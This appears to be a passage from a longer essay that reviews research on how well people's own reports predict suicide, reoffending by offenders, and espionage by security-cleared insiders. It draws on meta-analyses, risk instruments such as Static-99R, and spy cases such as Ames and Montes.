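*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies from 70 papers, covering about 4.67 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The odds of suicide were 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed suicidal thoughts as among those who had not. Of the people who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts (the sensitivity), and of those who did not die by suicide, 86% had not expressed them (the specificity). In the 29 studies that followed a defined group over time, 1.7% of people who had expressed such thoughts died by suicide over an average of 9.1 years.

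The table applies these results to groups of 10,000 people. The numbers of deaths were chosen to roughly reproduce the review's positive predictive values and do not come from the review itself. Those values were 1.7% overall, 3.9% for psychiatric patients and 0.3% in other settings, such as primary care, prisons and the military.

| Setting | Deaths by suicide | Had expressed thoughts | Had not | Expressed thoughts but did not die by suicide |
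| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All studies | 60 | 25 | 35 | 1,392 |
| Psychiatric patients | 165 | 76 | 89 | 1,869 |
| Other settings | 5 | 1 | 4 | 400 |

In the first row, a clinic that predicted suicide for everyone who expressed suicidal thoughts would be wrong about 1,392 people and would miss 35 of the 60 deaths. A person's estimated risk rises from 0.6% to about 1.7% if they express suicidal thoughts (a likelihood ratio of 2.9) and falls to about 0.4% if they don't (a ratio of 0.69). In the first section's example of job applicants, an admission had a ratio of 40 because hardly anyone without the disqualifying fact admitted to it. The ratio for expressing suicidal thoughts is much lower because many people who will never die by suicide truthfully report having them.

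The 1,392 people reported their thoughts at the time, and the studies checked those reports against what they did later, so they may have been right about themselves. Some may also be alive because they told someone and got help, in which case their answers were useful but still count as false alarms.

Outside psychiatric settings, sensitivity was only 22%, so almost 80% of the people who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts, though they had not necessarily denied having them. Only 19 of the 71 studies used a structured assessment. The other 52 relied on clinical judgments, and some patients they counted as having no suicidal thoughts may never have been asked directly.

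Averages also hide large differences between studies. McHugh and colleagues calculated that the odds ratio in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.42 to 28. A ratio below 1 would mean that people with suicidal thoughts were at lower risk. More specific statements may predict better. Four studies of suicide plans or threats had a pooled odds ratio of 8.5, compared with about 3 for studies of a wish to die or of unspecified thoughts.

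Hubers and colleagues estimated that 1.21% of psychiatric patients who had expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide in the first year, compared with 0.29% of those who had not. In non-psychiatric groups, the figures were 0.26% and 0.05%. Expressing suicidal thoughts thus seems to predict a larger relative increase in risk outside psychiatry, although the absolute risk is lower there. This difference is uncertain, because McHugh and colleagues found that the odds ratio did not differ significantly between the settings.

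### Why people who die have often reported nothing

Many people who die by suicide see a doctor shortly beforehand. Hubers and colleagues cite research finding that only 22% of those who had contact with a health professional in their last four weeks of life expressed suicidal intent. Some of the others may not have been asked. According to *Which PHQ-9 Items Can Effectively Screen for Suicide?*, patients often talk about physical problems and don't mention suicidal thoughts or plans unless asked directly.

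*Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide Among VA Patients?* avoids this problem because every patient in the study had answered item 9. It covered 391,492 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration, 310 of whom died by suicide within the study period of up to two years. Of those 310, 222 (71.6%) had answered "not at all" in their most recent questionnaire.

Some of them were probably hiding their thoughts. In earlier research that the study cites, veterans said they had denied suicidal thoughts because they were ashamed, did not want to confide in strangers or feared the consequences. A clinician may have the patient detained in a hospital, for example. Some people also risk losing their careers, as the Germanwings co-pilot did.

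Others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later. Only 19 of the 222 died within 30 days of their answer, and 62 died more than a year after it. The 19 are better evidence of concealment than the rest, but even an honest answer may become outdated within a few weeks. Researchers such as Evan Kleiman have used smartphones to ask people about suicidal thoughts several times a day. They found that the thoughts can rise and fall sharply within hours, so a patient who feels calm at an appointment may be in danger that night.

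Asking more often would help detect suicidal thoughts that come and go, but not those that people conceal. People who conceal their thoughts need a reason to think that an honest answer will not make things worse for them.

### What the questionnaire item adds

Item 9 missed most of the deaths, but it did separate veterans at higher and lower risk. The suicide rate per 100,000 people per year was 44 among those who answered "not at all", 101 for "several days", 147 for "more than half the days" and 176 for "nearly every day". An answer of "nearly every day" (likelihood ratio 3.3) is much more informative than "not at all" (0.82).

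The item also had incremental validity, meaning that it added to what the clinic already knew. After adjustment for age, sex, psychiatric diagnoses, the other eight items and the type of appointment, veterans who answered "nearly every day" had 2.85 times the risk of those who answered "not at all". A recorded diagnosis of depression was no longer a significant predictor once the analysis included patients' own ratings of their symptoms.

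The item gives similar results for suicide attempts. Psychiatric News (2013) describes a study by Gregory Simon and colleagues of outpatients with depression in Washington and Idaho. Within a year, about 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" had attempted suicide or died by it, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". The extra risk appeared within days and kept growing for months. The thoughts may come and go, but a tendency to have them seems to last, which is presumably why answers about the past two weeks predict attempts up to a year later.

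Simon's team later examined about 33,000 visits by nearly 6,000 people with schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders, and concluded that their answers about suicidal thoughts were also clinically useful, according to Psychiatric News (2019).

Questions about past acts may predict suicide attempts better than questions about present thoughts. *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9 Modified for Teens* examined a 13-item version of the questionnaire for adolescents and found that the item on past suicidal behavior was the strongest predictor of a later attempt. This item is still a self-report, but a past attempt doesn't fluctuate the way a mood does.

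### Health records with and without the patient's answers

Hospitals can also estimate suicide risk from health records, without asking the patient anything. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model that does this on the records of 77,973 patients as they received care. It predicted suicide attempts over the next 30 days well in non-psychiatric settings, but needed recalibration before use in new settings.

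To find out what self-report adds, researchers have to compare it with other sources in the same patients. Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report, and Electronic Health Records*, did this with 1,818 psychiatric patients in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The treating clinician estimated each patient's chance of attempting suicide, the patient answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes, and an algorithm calculated a risk score from the patient's earlier health records.

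The table shows how well each source predicted attempts, using the same index as for the polygraph, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source | Attempt within 1 month | Attempt within 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Self-report | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Health records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Health records and self-report | 0.77 | 0.79 |
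| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The six-month index was 0.65 with the health records alone, 0.77 with the patient's answers alone, and 0.79 with both. Twenty well-chosen questions, combined with the records, did about as well as the whole questionnaire.

The clinicians did worst even though they had interviewed the patients and could read the records. Nock and colleagues suggest that a medical history is too complex for a busy clinician to weigh precisely, and that patients may tell a computer things they would not tell a person. People also reported more drug use when they typed their own answers.

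The comparison probably makes self-report look somewhat better than it is. The researchers learned of attempts from medical records and follow-up surveys, so patients willing to report suicidal thoughts in the hospital may also have been more willing to report an attempt later. About a third of the patients did not complete the six-month survey. The figures in the table have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05, so the small differences between them are unreliable. The study also predicted attempts rather than deaths.

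In another study of 120,398 adult patient encounters, combining a records model with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of face-to-face questions, also gave better predictions than either alone.

Health records partly depend on what patients say, because clinicians write down their answers. Kate Bentley and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital built models from clinicians' structured suicide risk assessments. Their study covered 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*. The study did not establish how much the rest of the record would add to these assessments, and MGH Psychiatry News' *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians’ Assessments of Suicide Risk* lists that question as future work.

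### Tests meant to get around denial

Psychologists have also looked for signs of suicidal thinking that a patient can't easily hide. In the Death Implicit Association Test, the patient uses two keys to sort words about death, life, himself and other people as fast as possible. If he is quicker when "death" and "me" share a key than when "life" and "me" do, psychologists take this as a sign that he associates himself with death. The Suicide Stroop Task measures whether words about suicide slow him down when he names the color they are printed in.

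Nock and colleagues cite earlier studies in which both implicit tests predicted attempts after emergency visits. They included both in their own questionnaire but did not report a separate result for either, so the 0.77 for self-report includes whatever the reaction times contributed. The strongest predictors were the health record score and patients' direct answers about suicidal thoughts and behavior. This suggests the implicit tests added little in a group where many patients spoke openly. They might add more among patients who deny such thoughts, the group for whom a clinic would most want them.

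Implicit tests would be of limited use even among people who have not expressed suicidal thoughts, because few of them die by suicide. In the first table, 8,583 of the 10,000 people had not expressed suicidal thoughts, and 35 of them died by suicide. Suppose an implicit test flagged 80% of those 35 and cleared 80% of the other 8,548, which would be far better than most existing tools. It would flag 28 people who died by suicide and about 1,710 who did not.

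### The dispute over risk scores

Most existing tools for predicting suicide are weak. *Tools to Detect Risk of Death by Suicide* (2022) reviewed 30 studies and found that for most instruments a high score had a likelihood ratio of 2 or less. One exception was a version of the Columbia scale, which had a ratio of about 10 over three months among patients leaving an emergency department.

Machine learning models also miss more than half of suicides, though they raise far fewer false alarms than suicidal thoughts alone. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and judged only three to be at low risk of bias. In studies that followed patients over time, the models had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. Applied to the group of 10,000 with 60 deaths, they would identify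 27 of the people who died and raise 497 false alarms. Using suicidal thoughts alone identified 25 and raised 1,392 false alarms.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models should not be used to decide who gets care. Most patients a model flags would get intensive treatment they may not need, and most of those who later die by suicide would not get it. They see no reason to change clinical guidelines, which advise against using risk categories to allocate treatment after self-harm. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends that a mental health professional talk with every patient who has self-harmed about why it happened and what care they need.

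The best argument for risk scores is that some treatments are too scarce or intrusive to give everyone. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation which found that cognitive behavioral therapy could be cost-effective if the test used to allocate it had a sensitivity of at least 36% at a specificity of 95%, a standard the pooled models meet. They object that most of the people who needed the therapy would still fall below the cutoff. But if a service can treat only a few patients, choosing them at random would miss even more. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also describes the role of such models as debated.

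The two sides agree about inexpensive help such as safety planning and follow-up contact. Nock and colleagues say that even the lowest-risk patients in their emergency department were at high enough risk to justify both, so nobody needs a score to decide who gets them. They would use predictions for decisions such as whether to admit someone to a psychiatric hospital. The 28.7% of patients in their model's highest-risk group accounted for about 65% of the attempts in the next month, and 31% of the group made an attempt. That 31% is a much better basis for a decision than the 1.7% in the McHugh review, mainly because attempts were so common among the study's patients overall (12.9% made one within a month). These results don't show that anyone can predict deaths equally well.

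American health organizations also differ on whether to screen for suicide risk at all. According to Spittal and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force does not advise primary care doctors to screen their patients, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioral health services about suicidal thoughts. The two positions are partly compatible, because suicide is much more common among psychiatric patients.

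Clinicians still have reason to ask. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts is in distress and needs care, whether or not he would act on them. From his answers, the clinician can learn what has gone wrong, whether he has a plan and what might keep him safe, none of which a risk score can show. But using the answers for treatment can conflict with using them for prediction. If patients learn that a "yes" may lead to detention, those most afraid of it have a reason to say "no", which makes the answers less useful for both purposes.

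Asking about suicidal thoughts does harm if clinicians take a "no" as proof of safety. *Doctors, suicide and mental illness* describes a health service for doctors that assesses every patient's risk at the first appointment and reviews it when necessary. Of 21 doctors in its care who died, the service had rated 16 as low risk.

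## Why violence and reoffending assessments rely on records

Clinicians ask patients about suicide partly because a medical file can't show what someone is thinking today. A parole board, by contrast, usually has a long file on what a prisoner has done, and the prisoner has an obvious reason to make himself look safe. To estimate how likely he is to reoffend, psychologists use standard instruments with rules about which sources may affect the score, and most of these rules favor the file over his own account.

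### Which sources may set the score

Static-99R estimates the risk that a man who has committed a sexual offense will commit another. It is actuarial, meaning the assessor adds up points for facts that studies have linked to reoffending and looks up the total in a table. Its ten items cover the man's age and relationships, his criminal history, and his victims. The scoring manual, Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016), has different rules of evidence for each group.

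The five criminal history items require an official record. The man's own account can replace it only in rare cases, for example if he is a refugee and nobody can retrieve his records. The evidence must then be clear and convincing. The rules for the victim items are looser, so the assessor may accept his statement that a victim was a stranger if it is more likely than not to be true.

The assessor should try to confirm what a man says about his relationships, but may accept a credible account if that is impossible. A man who has never lived with a partner for two years gets one risk point. If nobody knows whether he has, he gets none, so missing information counts in his favor, whereas doubt in a security clearance decision counts against the applicant.

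A man's own account can also change how the assessor classifies a conviction. If his file shows an old conviction for trespassing at night and he confesses that it was voyeurism, the assessor counts it as a sexual offense. The assessor still counts a conviction he denies. The assessor normally ignores anything he first revealed in a polygraph examination, even if he repeats it later in treatment. One plausible reason is that polygraph tests prompt extra admissions, which would make a tested man look worse than an untested man who had done the same things.

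Other instruments leave more to the assessor. The HCR-20 uses structured professional judgment, in which the assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) was designed to measure psychopathic personality, not risk, but assessors use it to judge risk because it predicts violence.

| Instrument | What the assessor scores | Sources | If the person's account conflicts with the file |
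| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static-99R | Ten facts about age, relationships, offenses and victims | Official records, plus self-report for some items | The official record settles which convictions he has |
| HCR-20 | 20 risk factors, then an overall judgment | Files and an interview | The assessor decides which to believe |
| PCL-R | 20 traits and behaviors | Files and an interview | The assessor decides, and lying can itself raise the score |

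On the PCL-R, even a prisoner who makes a good impression may not benefit, because superficial charm is one of the traits.

### The case for relying on the file

One reason to prefer records is that prisoners gain by playing down what they have done. Walters (2006), in *Risk-Appraisal Versus Self-Report in the Prediction of Criminal Justice Outcomes*, accepts that some offenders put on a courteous front to get early release. But prisoners may lie less than this suggests. *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* describes a study in which Loza and colleagues asked prisoners about their past crimes, telling some that the answers were only for research and others that the answers would inform release decisions. They found no significant difference in what the two groups admitted. However, the prisoners may have assumed officials already knew about their crimes. They would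 have more to gain by lying about their plans or about crimes nobody had discovered.

A second reason is that past conduct predicts future conduct fairly well. *What Works!* (French, 2021) pooled 263 studies of general reoffending. Instruments made up entirely of fixed facts, such as past convictions, correlated .31 with reoffending, compared with .23 for those made up entirely of things that can change, such as attitudes and drug use. Instruments that combined the two but consisted mainly of changeable factors correlated .28. These results support asking about the past, but they don't show that the answers must come from records.

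Records also help assessors agree. In a comparison of 1,973 case files described by Public Safety Canada, clinicians and researchers gave the same total score on Static-99, the earlier version of Static-99R, in 64% of cases and came within one point of each other in 92%. One point can still matter, since a 3 on Static-99R means average risk and a 4 means above-average risk. CSG Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (2020) found that only two of 53 American studies reported whether assessors agreed.

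Finally, a defense lawyer may challenge the score in court. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed states to confine some sexual offenders for treatment after they have finished their sentences. The lawyer can check whether a conviction exists, but not whether an expert was right to find the man insincere. The possibility of a challenge also supports the manual's ban on adjusting scores, which applies even when following the rules "feels silly". The published reoffending rates apply only to men whom assessors scored in the same way. If a man threatens to harm his victims again, the assessor reports the threat separately and adds no points for it.

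Fixed rules don't eliminate partisanship, however. In Texas hearings about such confinement, experts on the same side agreed closely on Static-99 scores, with coefficients of .84 for one side and .95 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between experts on opposite sides was lower, at around .60.

### Violence that is missing from the file

The case for relying on records is weaker if they leave out much of what a person has done. The best evidence on this comes from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed people discharged from psychiatric hospitals in three American cities in the 1990s. University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data* reports that researchers enrolled 1,136 patients aged 18 to 40 and tried to interview each of them every ten weeks for a year after discharge. They also interviewed someone who knew the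 patient well, often a relative, and collected arrest and rehospitalization records. They defined violence as assaults that caused injury or involved a weapon, sexual assaults, and threats made with a weapon in hand.

*The MacArthur Risk Assessment Study* (Heilbrun and Witte, 1999) reports that agency records alone showed that 4.5% of patients had been violent. Adding reports from the patients and the people who knew them raised the figure to 27.5%. For lesser aggression, such as hitting someone without injuring them, it rose from 8.8% to 56.1%.

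*The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study Revisited* (Torrey, Stanley and colleagues, 2008) reports that 262 of the 951 patients whom researchers followed after discharge (27.5%) had committed a total of 608 violent acts. About half of the incidents involved hitting, kicking or similar attacks, and about a quarter involved a weapon. The rate for all discharged patients may be higher or lower, because many declined to take part, including 44% of those with schizophrenia.

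Patients themselves reported much of the unrecorded violence. Hardin and Scurich (2022) reanalyzed the data in *The dark figure of violence committed by discharged psychiatric inpatients* and found that 68% of the violent patients had reported violence that no agency had detected. Another 26% had both reported their violence and come to official attention, and only 5% were known from official sources alone. By this count, agencies had detected about 31% of the violent patients, whereas the original figures imply about 16% (4.5 out of 27.5). The two analyses probably counted detection differently, but in both, agencies failed to detect most of the violent patients.

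Not all of the missing violence was trivial. Hardin and Scurich found that detected and undetected violence involved similar types of acts but differed in location, victim and whether anyone was injured. RTI's *New study shows existing research hampers violence risk screening* reports that research without self-reports misses more than half of violent incidents.

The researchers paid the patients and had a federal certificate protecting the confidentiality of their answers, so the patients had good reason to be frank. A prisoner at a parole hearing has no such protection, so the study shows how much violence the records miss, but not how much of it a prisoner would admit.

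Incomplete records can also distort the research behind the instruments. Hardin and Scurich found that agencies were more likely to detect violence by patients with prior arrests or high psychopathy scores. Suppose 200 patients have prior arrests, 200 do not, and 60 in each group become violent. If agencies detect half of the violent patients in the first group and a quarter in the second, the records will include 30 violent patients with prior arrests and 15 without. A researcher who relied on those records would conclude that prior arrests double the risk of violence, even though patients in both groups were equally likely to become violent.

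### Questionnaires compared with risk instruments

Walters tested whether researchers were right to prefer risk instruments to offenders' own answers. He pooled 22 studies that had used both to predict misconduct in prison, reoffending or violence. The risk instruments predicted reoffending better overall. Their average correlation with violent reoffending was .24, compared with .17 for self-report, but these averages came from only nine comparisons.

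The content of the questionnaires made a large difference. Some measured general traits, such as anger or hopelessness, while others asked about topics more closely related to crime. For example, Loza and colleagues developed the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire to cover six areas that research had linked to reoffending. When Walters included only questionnaires with relevant content, self-report predicted about as well as the risk instruments. Adding either method to the other also improved predictions. Walters had helped create one of the questionnaires and one of the risk instruments he compared, so he had a stake in both methods.

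Combining a risk instrument with a questionnaire may improve prediction only slightly. If the instrument correlates .24 with violent reoffending, the questionnaire correlates .17, and the two correlate .30 with each other, the formula from the first section gives a combined correlation of about .26. If the two are uncorrelated, it rises to .29. But a questionnaire is cheap, so even a small improvement may be worth having.

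French's larger review shows how well instruments predicted general reoffending when assessors used different sources:

| Source of information | Average correlation with reoffending |
| --- | --- |
| File only | .31 |
| File, interview and questionnaire | .29 |
| File and interview | .25 |
| Questionnaire only | .24 |

Instruments that used a file and an interview did worse than those that used a file alone, which is a reason to doubt that an interview always helps. But these figures come from different instruments and groups of offenders, so they don't prove that interviews made the predictions worse.

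The comparison also favors files, because nearly all the studies measured reoffending with official records. A man the police watch more closely is likely to have both a longer file and more recorded reoffending. Studies of integrity tests instead favor self-reports when they check applicants' answers against what the applicants later admit. A fairer comparison would measure reoffending with records, confidential interviews and informants, as the MacArthur study measured violence.

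### Denial and remorse

Parole boards often want a prisoner to admit his crime and show remorse. But in 1998 and 2005, Karl Hanson, one of the creators of Static-99, and his colleagues pooled studies of sexual offenders and found almost no overall relation between denying an offense and committing another. None of the ten items on Static-99R covers denial or remorse.

Denial is not always a refusal to change, because people deny crimes for different reasons. One man may be planning to offend again, another may be ashamed or afraid of losing his family, and a third may be innocent. Expressions of remorse are also hard to interpret, since a prisoner who knows the board expects remorse has reason to express it whether or not he feels it. If 75% of the men who will reoffend say they are sorry and 80% of the others do, an apology has a likelihood ratio of 0.94 for reoffending and is almost no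 evidence either way.

Boards may still have reasons to consider denial. Some treatment programs require participants to discuss their offenses, and a supervising officer can plan better if a man explains how he came to offend. Victims and the public may also think he should accept responsibility before release. This moral argument for requiring an admission does not depend on whether denial predicts reoffending.

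The requirement is hard on an innocent prisoner, who can either tell the truth and look unrepentant or confess falsely and improve his chances of release. If he confesses, later assessors may mistake the admission in his file for independent evidence of his guilt.

### Bias in the record

Relying on records keeps a prisoner's lies out of the assessment, but errors or bias in policing can still affect his score. Static-99R counts charges as well as convictions. UNC School of Government's *Static-99R Coding Form* assigns two points for three to five earlier charges for sexual offenses, the same as for two or three convictions. Two men who have behaved identically can therefore get different scores if one lives where the police make more arrests. The same policing can also make that man's later offenses more likely to be recorded, so his higher score will seem accurate.

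In the Seattle research described earlier, police records matched Black boys' accounts of their offending much less closely than white boys' accounts. French found a similar difference in how well risk instruments predict recorded reoffending. The average correlation was .29 for white and Indigenous offenders but .17 for Black offenders and .16 for Hispanic offenders. The last two figures are less certain because they come from only 17 and 12 results. They also don't show whether the instruments overestimate or underestimate risk in these groups, since a correlation measures only how well scores rank people.

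Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) prisoner in Canada, argued in court that the risk assessment instruments the prison service had used on him were culturally inappropriate. A court agreed in 2015, but an appeal court overturned the decision in 2016. The Supreme Court of Canada then ruled that the prison service had breached its legal duty to take reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. French's figure for Indigenous offenders is reassuring about general reoffending, but it covers many instruments and does not show whether those used on Ewert predict violence or sexual offending equally well.

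Self-reports of later offending could help show how much of an instrument's apparent accuracy comes from policing. Only three of French's 746 correlations used self-reported reoffending alone. Those three ranged from .16 among women on probation to .39 among male prisoners, and were too few to compare with results from official records.

### How accurate the scores are

No instrument is clearly the best. Campbell, French and Gendreau (2007) pooled 88 studies in *Assessing the Utility of Risk Assessment Tools and Personality Measures*. Correlations with violent reoffending ranged from .22 for the HCR-20 to .32 for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial instrument that assessors score from files. The PCL-R fell between them. They also found that structured professional judgment predicted general reoffending about as well as actuarial scoring.

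Static-99R has an accuracy index of about 0.70, on the scale used earlier for the polygraph, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men will commit another recorded sexual offense, and the scores of those who will and those who won't follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that flags 180 of the 900 men who won't reoffend (20%) will also flag about 46 of the 100 who will. Only about 20% of the flagged men will reoffend, and the cutoff will miss about 54 of the 100 who do.

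A proposed American system of risk levels has a top level for people who are virtually certain to reoffend. According to the manual, no Static-99R score puts a man in that level, because sexual reoffending is too rare to predict with such confidence.

Scores rank men by risk more reliably than they predict how many will reoffend, because reoffending rates at the same score differ between groups. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) updated the estimated rates and added guidance on men who have spent time in the community without a new sexual offense. According to Public Safety Canada, the risk roughly halves with every five such years, so a man with a 20% risk at release would have about a 10% risk after five years and 5% after ten. These estimates also depend on records, because researchers count a man as offense-free if no new sexual offense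 has come to official attention.

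## Cleared insiders who became spies or leakers

A clean record is weaker evidence of trustworthiness for someone with access to secrets than for a released offender, because a spy's record stays clean until somebody catches him. The offender looks safer with every year he goes without a new offense. A spy may also have deserved his clearance when he got it. The agency judges him as he is at the time, and may then rely on that judgment for decades.

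### Three ways a clearance can fail

Some people lie during vetting to get access to secrets. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how a Cuban intelligence officer recruited Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, then told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. Myers became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance. The couple spied for about 30 years before their arrest in 2009.

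Others change after they are hired. Harold Nicholson had been a CIA officer since the 1980s when he began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He blamed a bitter and expensive divorce. If that is true, he could have answered every question honestly when the CIA hired him, much as a patient can truthfully deny suicidal thoughts and become suicidal a year later.

An agency can also have warning signs in its files or among its staff and do nothing about them. Stricter screening of applicants would not have stopped Nicholson, and later checks are useless if officials ignore the results.

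Screening catches some people who lie when they apply. Glenn Shriver took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. He hid his Chinese contacts on his CIA application, and federal agents arrested him in 2010 before he saw any classified documents.

According to *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), spies who hid their intentions when hired are less common than those whose later circumstances made spying attractive. The ages in Herbig's study fit this, since about half of the people who began spying or related offenses after 1989 were 40 or older at the time, though many of them had no clearance.

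### What 209 cases have in common

In 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about 20 years, the Pentagon set up the research center that published Herbig's study. A commission under General Richard Stilwell had called for research on personnel security. According to *Espionage*, a government training paper, the commission specifically wanted to know how well background investigations work, including the personal history forms and interviews in which applicants describe themselves.

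The center built a database of Americans involved in espionage, which covered 209 people by 2015. Most had been convicted, but some had defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors. The database covers leaks to the press, illegal exports and work as an unregistered foreign agent as well as ordinary spying.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
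| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 75% | 68% | 55% | 66% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% | 58% |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% | 26% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% | 27% |

Of the 209, 138 had a clearance when they began. Another 62 had none, and the status of the other nine is unknown. A third of those without a clearance worked with an accomplice who had access to secrets.

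Foreign intelligence services recruited only 57 of the 207 people whose route into spying is known. The others volunteered or joined through a friend or relative. Heuer likewise found in an earlier government paper that about 75% of the cleared Americans arrested over 20 years had volunteered or joined a friend who had.

Money was the only or main motive for 102 people. For 52 it was loyalty to another country or cause, and for 27 it was resentment, usually about work. Loyalty has become more important, and among those who began after 1989 it was almost as common a motive as money.

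In Herbig's account, a personal problem grows over several months, and then a smaller event sets off the act, as when someone going through a divorce gets one more lawyer's bill. In the six months before they began, 68 of the 209 reportedly had trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems, 20 had started an affair and 19 had separated or divorced. These categories overlap. The researchers mostly took the details from news reports and court papers written after the arrest, so they probably missed some problems and may have overstated the importance of others.

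Few spies were caught through their own confessions. Confessions accounted for 24 of the 258 instances in which the method of detection is known, while surveillance and tips together accounted for 154. Agencies often conceal how they caught someone, so these figures are rough.

Nicholson failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995, which led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him 13 months later. The test was useful here because investigators treated the result as a reason to look at the records, but one success doesn't show that polygraph tests are accurate.

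### The spies nobody caught

The database contains no loyal employees, so it can't be used to answer the Stilwell commission's question about forms and interviews. A third of the spies had trouble with debt, but such trouble is a useful warning sign only if it is much less common among loyal people with clearances.

It also leaves out spies who were never caught, and they may differ from the rest. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analyzed an earlier version with 148 cases. Almost 40% of the volunteers were stopped before they passed any information, compared with 7% of the recruits. Volunteers often walk into an embassy that the FBI is watching, or offer their secrets to an undercover agent.

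If volunteers are easier to catch, the database overstates the share of spies who volunteer. Suppose agencies eventually catch 80% of volunteers but only 40% of recruits. If 58% of the spies they catch are volunteers, volunteers make up only about 41% of all spies.

Drug and alcohol abuse raises the same problem. Fischer found abuse in at least 42% of the cases, and it was more common among people caught before they passed anything than among successful spies. Abuse may make people more likely to spy, or it may make them careless and easier to catch.

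Herbig calls the fall in long spying careers, from 37% to 18%, a heartening finding for counterespionage. Some of the fall would appear even if agencies had not got better at catching spies. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who began in 2000 and was still undetected is missing from the count. If half of all spies lasted 2 years and half lasted 20, a count of those caught within 15 years of starting would include only the 2-year spies, and long careers would seem to have disappeared.

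Even basic facts can be uncertain. Herbig's list of cases dates the start of Ana Montes's spying to 1980, but according to the text she met her recruiter in 1984.

### Montes, Ames, Hanssen and Teixeira

Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, so any assurance of loyalty she gave the agency was false from the start. Marta Velazquez, a fellow student in Washington, had recruited her, and the two had gone to Cuba for training that March. Montes became the agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years.

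Records would have done little to expose Montes. She and Velazquez flew to Madrid and continued on false passports, so her own passport would presumably have shown only a trip to Spain. She spied out of conviction and took little money, so her bank account showed no sign of spying. Her training had included practice polygraph tests, and she passed a real one in 1994.

In 1996 a colleague told a security officer that he thought Montes might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing. He filed the interview away until 2000, when he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

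Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years when he began spying for the Soviet Union in April 1985, so his original clearance may well have been sound. He told people his new wealth came from his wife's family in Colombia. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague reported that he was living beyond his means.

The CIA could have compared his story with his bank records and what his wife's family owned. It did look into his finances, but slowly and with long interruptions. In the meantime he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. The 1991 examiners did not know everything the CIA's investigators had learned about his money. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after he began spying.

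Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first sold secrets to the Soviets in 1979. He spied on and off until his arrest in February 2001, and the FBI never gave him a polygraph test in that time. He might have passed one, given how often the test errs. The FBI also never required him to fill in a detailed financial disclosure form, and he kept some of the Soviet money in a savings account in his own name. His brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, later said he had told a supervisor in 1990 about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, and that nothing came of it.

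After Hanssen's arrest, FBI director Louis Freeh concluded that the bureau needed an outside review of its security, and the Commission on FBI security programs (2002) carried it out.

Jack Teixeira, a young technician at an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted classified documents in an online chat group. He had signed the usual promise to protect secrets, but he was more candid with his friends in the group and told them he was breaking the rules.

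In September 2022 his superiors learned that he had been taking notes on classified material, and the next month they told him to stop looking into intelligence unrelated to his job. In January 2023 a colleague saw him doing it again. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in the unit had deliberately withheld the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

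The unit did not need a better test to stop Teixeira sooner. Someone only had to report what several people already knew.

### Automated checks between investigations

For decades the government's main protection against changes in clearance holders was the periodic reinvestigation, a new background check every several years. It is replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. An arrest or a large new debt can trigger an alert, which an investigator may follow up.

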